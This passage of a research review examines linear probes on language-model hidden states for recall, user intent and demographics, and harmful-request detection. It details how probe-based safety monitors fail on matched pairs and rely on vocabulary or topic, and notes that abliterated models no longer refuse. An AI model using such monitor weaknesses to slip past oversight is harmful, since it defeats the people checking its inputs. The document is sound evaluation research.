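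Their second task required combining two invented facts, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen. Again, some training answers were wrong. On these questions, a linear probe at layer 5 recovered the correct person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

The researchers also removed the directions from which a probe could decode the intermediate person, Drew. A model that had memorised a wrong answer to the whole question wouldn't need Drew, yet the removal made the memorised answer less likely. The effect was smaller than on questions answered correctly. One of their controls was weak because it removed a single random direction, while each round of the real procedure could remove up to about 20. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the number of directions removed.

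Du and colleagues' models both reasoned and recalled while answering a single question, and recall seemed to build on the computation. These results count against the idea that a model is either in a reasoning mode or in a memory mode. A probe that finds the correct sum in the hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model's answer came from that sum. The models were small, but a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 trained from scratch on the additions gave similar results.

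Du and colleagues also compared the same problems before and after memorisation. After 1,000 training steps, the model correctly computed 3536 + 4028 as 7564, but the finished model recalled the wrong answer, 6108. The neuron with the most influence on this error had an activation of 2.07 in the earlier model and 0.18 in the finished one. The researchers then copied MLP activations for the same problems from the earlier model into the finished one. This removed much of the support for the memorised answers and had only a slight effect on new sums. The comparison keeps the question and its format the same, but the two models also differ in how long they were trained.

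### The same question, recalled or computed

A decisive experiment would avoid that difference too. Researchers could write a large set of arithmetic problems in one format, all within the model's ability, and randomly divide them into sets A and B. They would then train one copy of the model repeatedly on set A with its answers and another on set B with its answers, keeping the training otherwise identical. Each problem would then be familiar to only one copy.

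Each model would need its own probe, since the two models may not use the same directions. Each probe would be trained to separate familiar problems from new ones, then tested on problems left out of its training. Because the familiar problems are chosen at random, a classifier given only the text should score around 50%. If the probe scored higher, the problems' numbers, topic and difficulty couldn't explain it.

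*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes the same argument about detecting leaked benchmark questions. It identifies random assignment before training as the only exact way to make the two sets comparable, and recommends reading the hidden state before the answer appears, because later states may reveal how well the model is doing. An earlier probe for training data had reached an AUROC of 0.698 on a collection whose familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different periods. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with both sets taken from the same dataset. Braun's own method found no reliable signal in such models either. One result had p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the baseline.

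Even a probe that succeeded might detect only that the question was in the training data, not that the model was recalling the answer. The experiment therefore needs a third random group, whose questions appear in training equally often but without answers. A probe for recall should separate these from the questions that appeared with answers. The researchers should also confirm that the model recalls the answers, for example by changing one number in a familiar problem and checking whether the model still gives the old result.

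Much of the material already exists. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) released pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that one also saw inserted texts, including questions from standard benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each question to appear between 0 and 256 times, so one could check whether a probe's score rises with the number of copies. Some of these benchmarks are unsuitable, such as PopQA, which asks for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. WinoGrande, which asks what a word in an ambiguous sentence refers to, would be a better choice, restricted to questions that the model without the insertions already answers correctly. The group of questions without answers would require new training.

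Wrong labels would also allow a direct test of steering. If Hong and colleagues' direction controls whether a model reasons or recalls, then computing a similar direction in Du and colleagues' finished model and steering with it should make the model answer 7564 instead of 6108. Random directions of the same length should rarely do so.

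## What can a probe read about the user and what the user wants?

Researchers use the word "intent" for at least four different things. Suppose someone types "Write a reference for my tenant in under 200 words":

| Sense of intent | In this message | Is it in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a reference | Yes |
| Constraint | Stay under 200 words | Yes |
| Kind of person asking | A landlord | "My tenant" suggests it |
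| Private purpose | Help a good tenant, or get a bad one to leave | No |

The task and the constraint make up the expressed request. A probe that works for one of the four kinds of intent may fail for the others, so a claim that a probe reads intent means little unless it specifies which kind.

### The text sets a limit

For a given model, hidden states depend only on the text it has processed. If two landlords send the same message, one to help a tenant and the other to get rid of one, the model computes identical states and any probe gives both the same score. If 90 out of 100 people who send this message want to help, a probe can be right at most 90% of the time, and only by missing the other ten. More generally, for a text x and a purpose y,

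best possible accuracy = Σ P(x) × max P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all texts and the maximum over all purposes. A longer conversation can raise this limit, but a better probe can't. The model may recognise hints that a human reader would miss, because it has learned from its training data who tends to write what, but the hints still have to be in the text.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses such limits to interpret probe scores. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and the floor is the score of an input-only baseline, such as a word-count classifier. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

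U = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, a probe that scores 0.75 covers half the gap. In the landlord example, always guessing "help" scores 90%, which is also the ceiling, so a probe's score of 90% would be no evidence that it had read what the user wants.

### What does the request require?

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed for what a request requires, which an AI system has to work out before it can choose a tool. They trained one linear probe for each of three yes-or-no properties on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token before the response, and tested the probes on 920 others. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

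| Property | Best layer (of 32) | Probe (% correct) | Model's own classification (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires outside information | 14 | 97.3 | 78.8 |
| Requires calculation or other processing | 7 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Changes something, such as a booking | 16 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| All three correct | | 94.0 | 68.0 |

For the last column, the researchers explained the properties to each model, gave it four examples and asked it to classify each request. Across the four models, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 54.3% to 69.5% for the models' own classifications. Choo and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain the information but the models don't reliably express it.

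The models never had to use a tool, so this gap is between two ways of classifying a request, not between what a model encodes and what it does. Much of the gap may also come from the probe's training. A text classifier that counted words and short strings of letters, trained on the same 1,600 requests, got all three properties right 86.0% of the time. It beat Llama's own classifications by 18 points without access to Llama's hidden states. The probe beat the text classifier by the remaining 8 of the 26 points.

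The labels depend on what the user explicitly asks for. Under the researchers' Literal Verb Rule, "find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one, while "verify availability and book" is labelled as a change. The verb that decides the label is in the prompt, so the 99.2% result is less impressive than it looks.

A harder test used 220 requests with misleading words. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live stock, but the answer is in the request. The probes got all three properties right for 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. This is better evidence that the hidden states contain more than surface cues, although the probes' accuracy also fell by at least 30 percentage points.

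Whether the models use this information when they choose a tool remains untested.

### Requests that leave something out

Sometimes a question doesn't make clear what the user wants. "Who was the president in 1989?" has no single answer until the user names a country. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate such questions from clearer versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the hidden states at layer 14 over all tokens. Across three models and two datasets, the probes were 90.7% to 97.1% accurate. Probes that used only one coordinate of the hidden state in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, or three in Llama 3.1 8B, were nearly as accurate.

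The clear versions are mostly longer, because the way to clarify a question is to add words. This is a serious confound when the probe reads an average. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates take enormous, nearly constant values at a few tokens, such as the first one, whatever the text says. In Mistral-7B this happens at coordinate 2070, which is also the coordinate that Zhang and colleagues identified as encoding ambiguity. If the coordinate has a value M at one token and is close to zero elsewhere, its average over T tokens is about

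M / T

Dividing M = 300 by the number of tokens gives 30 for a 10-token question and about 21 for a 14-token one, so the probe could be measuring length. The real relationship with length is less exact, because punctuation and words such as "of" can also trigger the large values in Mistral.

Length would also explain why the same coordinates worked on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested their small probes on 1,000 trivia questions, which are mostly clear, and the probes classified 89% to 98% of them correctly. A length detector could do as well if trivia questions tend to be long. Comparing the probes with question length alone, or matching the two versions for length, would show whether the probes detect more than length.

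Zhang and colleagues also steered the models on ambiguous questions that the models had originally answered. Steering all coordinates made the models decline or ask for clarification in 54% to 93% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when steering only the selected coordinates. But the steering direction may represent declining to answer more than ambiguity, because it came from comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear ones.

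Recognising ambiguity doesn't guarantee a useful response. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when simply given the question. The study tests behaviour, not hidden states.

### Will the model follow the constraint?

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction, rather than what the instruction is. They combined 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords, avoiding others or ending with a given sentence. A program could check every response, so the labels required no judgement about what the user meant.

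On new tasks with types of instruction seen in training, probes at the end of the prompt reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. Layers 14 to 16 did only slightly better than the others. On a type of instruction absent from training, the average AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56. Training on 25 types, with 20 tasks each, didn't help.

A probe could produce this pattern by recognising only the type of instruction. Suppose a model obeys one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, with equally many prompts of each. Then 75% of the successes come from the first type and 87.5% of the failures come from the second. A probe that detects only the type ranks a random success above a random failure with probability 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.66, and ties with probability 0.31. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81, in the middle of the reported range. Such a probe would be useless on a new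 type. Success rates did differ between types, and Phi-3, the model with the highest AUROC, obeyed one of the five types every time. Computing the AUROC separately for each type would show how much the probes detect beyond the type of instruction.

Heo and colleagues then steered the last layer along the direction:

| Model | Constraints obeyed, no steering (%) | Random direction (%) | Probe's direction (%) |
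|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The gains are small but consistent, and response quality didn't fall. The researchers trained the direction on the same prompts used for this test, though they report similar but slightly worse results with separate prompts.

To interpret the direction, they changed 20 prompts about forbidden keywords in three ways: rephrasing the prompt, making the instruction easier, and choosing a more familiar task. Rephrasing moved the hidden states most closely along the direction. They conclude that the direction mainly tracks phrasing, which might explain why rewording a prompt can make a model follow it. But rephrasing can also change the request. In one of their examples, an instruction to include four keywords becomes one to include "coding, Python, computer,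 or experience", which a reader could take as asking for only one of them.

### Who is asking?

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that shows users its estimates of their age, gender, education and wealth. The estimates come from linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B. No suitable collection of conversations with labelled users existed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate conversations, telling them, for example, to make the conversation reflect a male user.

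One set of probes read the model's state after an added sentence, "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. As with V-probing, the model might work out the answer only in response to the added words. A second set read the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, and did almost as well. Garg later trained a classifier on the same conversations that used only counts of words and short strings of letters:

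| Attribute | Probe after added sentence (%) | Probe at end of message (%) | Text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Gender (two groups) | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Education (three levels) | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Wealth (three levels) | 97 | 95 | 96 |

Chen and colleagues argued that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But word counts predict the attribute just as well, so the accuracies don't establish that the model represents its user. Garg points out that they don't rule it out either, because the conversations were written to make the attribute obvious.

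Some of the cues come from the model that wrote the conversations rather than from the role it was playing. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, it scored 88% for age and 90% for wealth, compared with 93% and 97% after training on Llama's conversations.

The steering results are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and shifted the hidden states in layers 20 to 29 towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then tried to match each pair of responses to the right groups, which guessing would achieve half the time. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions with the directions from the end of the message, and for 80% to 93% with those from the added sentence, even though the latter read the user slightly better. Steering could change more than tone. After the researchers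 set the user's wealth to "low", the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

Nineteen people also tried the chatbot. After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed an adult woman with a college education would have scored at least 82%, because every participant had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

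### Conversations with real people

Real users don't write to show their age or education. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using about 34,500 conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. No participant appeared in both the training and test data.

The probes usually did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. Performance was measured by macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, counts every group equally and is 100 for a perfect probe. The best scores were around 40 with all the groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict. The low scores don't seem to be due only to the limits of linear probes. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger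 model, to describe the users, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

Even a probe's modest success may come from the topic of conversation. Younger participants talked more about job searches, for example, so a probe for age could partly be detecting those conversations. The topic also affects the models' advice. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added salary questions to the conversations, the models recommended lower salaries after talk of job searches and higher ones after talk of luxury travel. The recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the averages for demographic groups differed by no more than $571. Steering along an "age" direction could therefore change salary advice even if the direction represents job hunting.

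A user's tastes can be equally hard to read. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gave a model written profiles of 1,500 users and probed for the genre that dominated each user's past reviews. The probe was 44.9% accurate, which is worse than the 53.0% it would have scored by always guessing romance. The hidden states formed clear clusters, but these followed the wording of the profiles.

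### Labels for something nobody observed

Each way of labelling users gives the probe a different shortcut:

| Source of the label | What the label records | What the probe may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversation | The role in the writer's instructions | Stereotypes and the writing model's style |
| Stated role, such as "I'm a retired teacher" | The role in the prompt | The words that state it |
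| Model judge | The judge's reading of the text | The words the judge relies on |
| Survey | What people report about themselves | Topics common in each group |

Combining methods doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4's labels matched 88% to 95% of the roles for age, gender and wealth in Chen and colleagues' conversations, so the roles were recognisable from the text, which is also why word counts succeeded.

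Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested what probes learn from stated roles. They put cues about the user in front of ordinary instructions and trained probes on these prompts. In three models, the probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on further prompts of this kind, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

Their alternative is to take the labels from the model. After each conversation, they ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, reorder the options to cancel any bias towards a particular letter, and average the answers. The label is the model's inference about the user, which may be wrong. This is the right target for explaining the model's behaviour, but not for learning who the user is. Probes trained on these labels scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations. The test labels came from the same questions,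 which favours these probes over the ones trained on cues. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show how well the wording of the conversation alone predicts them.

Holmov and colleagues also trained two matrices, A and B. A compresses the hidden state h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and B adds them to a state h′ in a copy of the model that sees only the question:

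v = Ah, and then h′ → h′ + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives the same answers as the model that read the conversation. Steering through B changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for an ordinary difference-in-means direction and 13% for a random one. B did better partly because training optimised it to change answers to these questions. The steering was also imprecise, changing answers about other attributes 37% of the time. It affected open-ended responses too, including film recommendations. Changing the intent the model attributed to the user changed whether it refused harmful requests.

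None of these labels records a user's private purpose. Researchers could create such labels by randomly assigning purposes to volunteers, who would then write their own messages. For example, some might request a reference for a tenant they want to help, and others for a tenant they want to move out. A text classifier trained on the messages would give a baseline for the probe to beat. If human readers guessed the purpose more accurately than the probe, the probe would have missed evidence in the text.

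## Can a probe tell a harmful request from a legitimate one?

Companies that run language models want to catch requests for help with fraud, violence and other crimes. Probes can look for these requests with little extra computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Researchers often describe what they are detecting as "harmful intent", but their labels describe the expressed request, not the user's private purpose. Probes separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on standard collections. They do much worse when both kinds of request concern the same material, such as a request to deploy a piece of malware and a request to analyse it.

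### A hundred examples of each kind

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The models from each family were a base model, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, with weights edited to stop it refusing requests. The training data were 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca.

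AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from every prompt.

The resulting directions had an average AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, they detected 79.7% of harmful ones. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests absent from training, their average AUROC against Alpaca was 0.96.

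The abliterated models gave almost the same AUROC as the instruction-tuned ones, so a probe can identify a harmful request from the hidden states of a model that no longer refuses it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found the same in models that had lost some of their refusals by accident. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank until it was trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples. Across 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, the original model's probe still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even though one of those models complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

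### Two directions from one layer

A probe can read the last token's state or use max-pooling, which keeps each coordinate's largest value across all tokens. If a two-token request has the states (1, 5) and (3, 2), the last token gives (3, 2) and max-pooling gives (3, 5).

Llorente-Saguer compared the directions that these two options produce in the instruction-tuned models, using the same layer and prompts. The directions were about 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.29), so they have little in common. Even so, each separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the other kind of vector, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99.

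Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token direction from the hidden states and trained new probes. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token probes but changed by at most 0.02 for max-pooling probes. A probe for harmful requests therefore finds a direction that separates them from legitimate ones in one particular summary of the hidden states, rather than a unique "intent" feature. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has several features related to harm or a single one that looks different in each summary.

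The choice of token also affects which requests a probe flags. Cao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last token of the chat template, the standard text that software adds before the model's answer. They tested both probes on sources absent from training, including harmless requests written to sound harmful:

| Token | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests flagged |
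|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

They suggest that the state at the end of the template reflects the model's inclination to refuse, while the state at the end of the request more closely reflects the request's content. But the flagging rates don't show which token is more informative, because raising the template probe's threshold would also lower both of its rates.

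Instruction tuning can move the direction too. In three of the four families that Llorente-Saguer studied, a direction from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma-3, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for the tuned model's direction.

### Near-perfect scores that don't transfer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's state in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets.

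Accuracy dropped by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a new harmless collection, but by 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B classified every HarmBench request as harmless.

Each of these test sets contains only one class, so a badly placed threshold could give 0% accuracy on harmful requests even with a perfect AUROC. The low accuracies therefore don't directly contradict Llorente-Saguer's AUROC of 0.96, but they do show that these probes were unusable as they stood.

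The training data may partly explain the failures. The probe that missed all of HarmBench was trained on a set of forbidden questions as harmful examples and on instructions from Alpaca as harmless ones. It could have separated them by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. That rule would fail on AdvBench, where the harmful requests are instructions.

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

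- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from individual words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data and usually above 95%.
- **Harmless substitutes.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of requests and kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless.
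- **New phrasing.** GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests. In the combinations tested, the probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- **Trigger words.** The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

They conclude that the probes rely on instruction patterns and trigger words. The substitution experiment has a weakness, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the new requests may therefore have looked like misspelt harmful ones, and paraphrasing could have corrected the spelling as well as changing the style.

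The probes' training also didn't require them to distinguish style from harm, since the two always occurred together. The hidden states may therefore contain more information about harm than the probes learned to use. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets. Asking about the requests with harmless substitutes would have been a harder test of whether the models can recognise harm.

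Vocabulary alone can often help predict the labels in safety datasets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained word-count classifiers on 14 public safety datasets and obtained AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe's high score on such data is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

### Seventy pairs about the same material

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether probes trained on broad data can separate harmful from legitimate requests about a single topic. The main test set has 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one.

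The probes were close to Llorente-Saguer's. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, using max-pooling. Another 100 of each determined the layer and the threshold, which lay at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores so that the probe would catch about 95% of such requests. Schwarz then applied the probe and its threshold unchanged to new data. The broad test used other AdvBench requests and the harmless XSTest prompts:

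| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

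The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were abliterated versions. The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. At the original thresholds, though, they blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, compared with at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

Three further sets, with 380 pairs between them, gave similar results. The AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test.

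### Why good rankings don't give a usable threshold

Suppose a probe gives these scores to two pairs:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Pair one | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pair two | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In both pairs, the probe scores the harmful request above the harmless one. A threshold of 0.5 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the harmless request at 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 lets both harmless requests through but misses the harmful one at 0.6. At 0.65, the probe makes both mistakes. The AUROC is 0.75 because it also compares requests across pairs, and the harmful request at 0.6 scores below the harmless one at 0.7.

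This happens when the score depends more on the topic than on the requested action. Let t be the topic's contribution and a the action's, so that a harmful request scores t + a and its partner t − a. In the example, t is 0.8 for pair one and 0.5 for pair two, and a is 0.1. Since the topic cancels within a pair, the harmful request always wins by 2a, however small that is. A common threshold has to lie above every harmless score and below every harmful one, which requires

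largest t − smallest t < 2a

No threshold works here, because the difference between topics is 0.3 and 2a is only 0.2. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca is likely to give weight to topic, because topic alone separates most of the two collections. In practice, a user's request arrives without a matching request to compare it with, so the monitor can't use the probe's correct ranking within pairs.

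Choosing a better threshold helps only partly. Schwarz fitted new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on others, then averaged the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked. This average error was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, trained on the same broad data, instead let too many harmful requests through. They caught only 20% to 67% of them, while blocking at most 21% of the legitimate ones. Their thresholds came from the same rule, so the difference lay in where the new scores fell. Logistic regression also ranked requests somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

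Schwarz applies the term "Entanglement Wall" when a probe meets five criteria. The probe does very well on broad data, loses more than 0.10 in AUROC on the pairs, and still ranks pairs better than chance. At its original threshold, it misses too many harmful requests or blocks too many harmless ones, and its average error stays above 20% after the threshold is refitted. Three of the five probes met all five criteria with 95% confidence. The evidence for the two Qwen probes was mixed, mainly because the lower confidence limit of their average error was 17%, below the 20% criterion.

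The pairs are not perfectly matched. An automated judge rated 92.9% of them as sharing a topic, but only 72.1% as similar in form. It agreed with 94.2% of Schwarz's labels for individual requests, and removing the requests where it disagreed hardly changed the results.

### What the tests held constant

The three studies seem to disagree about whether probes detect harmful requests, but they compared different things:

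| Test | Similar in both classes | Free to differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer: new harmful collections against Alpaca | Final punctuation | Topic, wording and harm | AUROC of 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues: harmful requests and harmless substitutes | Sentence structure | The harmful content | 8–37% of the substitutes correctly classified |
| Schwarz: matched pairs | Topic and, less closely, form | The requested action | AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86 |

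A broadly trained probe can rely less on topic and style as harmful and harmless requests become more alike. Llorente-Saguer's result shows that a linear probe can recognise the kinds of request found in harmful collections, but not that it can detect what someone wants to do with the same material.

XSTest is an apparent exception. Its harmless prompts contain alarming words, and Llorente-Saguer's directions still separated them from harmful collections with AUROCs of at least 0.975, but the harmful requests came from other sources. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca data, one using words and the other short strings of letters, and they separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. Sharing some alarming words with harmful requests evidently doesn't make these prompts hard to recognise.

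On the matched pairs, the same text classifiers scored 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance, while the hidden-state probes scored at least 0.70. Some signal beyond vocabulary therefore transferred to the pairs, which is evidence against the strongest reading of Wang and colleagues' conclusion. However, the signal was too weak to support a common threshold.

### Would more varied training data help?

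Adding a few sources to the training data doesn't seem to be enough to make a probe reliable on new ones. Cao and colleagues trained on two harmful and two harmless collections, with 432 requests of each kind. Their probes were almost perfect on other requests from these sources, even on 202 pairs with equal word counts. On new sources, the AUROC fell to 0.83–0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary, and to 0.67–0.93 when they were written to sound harmful.

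Schwarz got better results from a larger collection of 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best method adjusted for how the coordinates vary together before comparing the two classes. In three models, it ranked all 70 pairs correctly and reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974.

With thresholds set on the larger collection, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. Both methods did much better than the original probes, but Schwarz also changed the prompt format, the way of combining tokens and the formula for the direction. Training the original method on the larger collection would show how much the data contributed.

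### Would matched pairs help?

Training on matched pairs keeps a probe from using the topic as a shortcut. When Schwarz trained probes on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 and the average error was 4% to 11%. These probes also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. The distinction was therefore linearly decodable, but probes trained on the broad data had not learned it.

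But a predictor using word counts scored 0.955 after training on the same pairs, and the hidden states did not measurably improve on text-based predictors. The harmful and legitimate versions must therefore differ systematically in wording. A probe could learn how the language model that wrote the pairs tends to phrase legitimate work, and real analysts might write differently.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tests this on data from different authors. The probes were trained on XSTest, which has harmful counterparts to its harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?" for the question about Python. On types of prompt left out of training, probes on four base models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier.

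On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests. With the threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. So a probe trained on pairs can learn more than vocabulary, but it may still depend on how the pairs were constructed.

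Wu and Wei built a much larger dataset, with more than 520,000 pairs. They used Claude to rewrite requests from public collections and to give each a harmless version that shares as many words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money" notes.

Verbal cues were hard to remove, even with a program that tracked them during the writing. Pairs with the word "own" only in the harmless version outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmful version by 14,815. After editing, the difference was still 5,988.

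Wu and Wei trained probes on this dataset and five others, using up to a million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For probes that read every layer and token, the error roughly followed

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant. More labels bring the error closer to the floor, and the floor is lower in larger models. Their most detailed results concern true and false statements. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on that task, the formula gives errors of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000, but the floor is also about 0.10, so further labels would hardly help.

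The same pattern held for harmful requests, with different constants. But each test set was built the same way as its training data, so the formula predicts how well a probe will learn a given dataset. It doesn't predict how well the probe will perform on requests that other people wrote.

### Would more context help?

Some requests are ambiguous without context. One of Wu and Wei's pairs labels "Their account numbers, please" as harmful and "Their auction numbers, please" as harmless, although a bank employee might have a good reason to send the first. As with the two landlords who send the same message, the information needed to judge the request has to come from outside the message.

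Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I the user's intent and C the context, including the user's role and authorisation. The study's probes received only T. A user's claim to be an authorised analyst would change T, but anyone can make that claim. Schwarz suggests that a safety system should use authenticated evidence of a user's role and permissions directly, though the study didn't test such a system.

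There is some evidence that probes can use context once it is in the prompt. In another of Wu and Wei's tasks, both examples in a pair contain the same request, usually with a model's response, but quote different rules. The probe has to predict whether the content breaks the quoted rule, so detecting harmful content isn't enough. Error fell slowly with model size in all five families they tested. In Gemma-4, doubling the model's size reduced error by about 3%. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, which combine human votes, listed categories and other models' judgements. A similar experiment could keep the request fixed and change only a verified statement of the user's authorisation.

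## What happens when intent probes run on live traffic?

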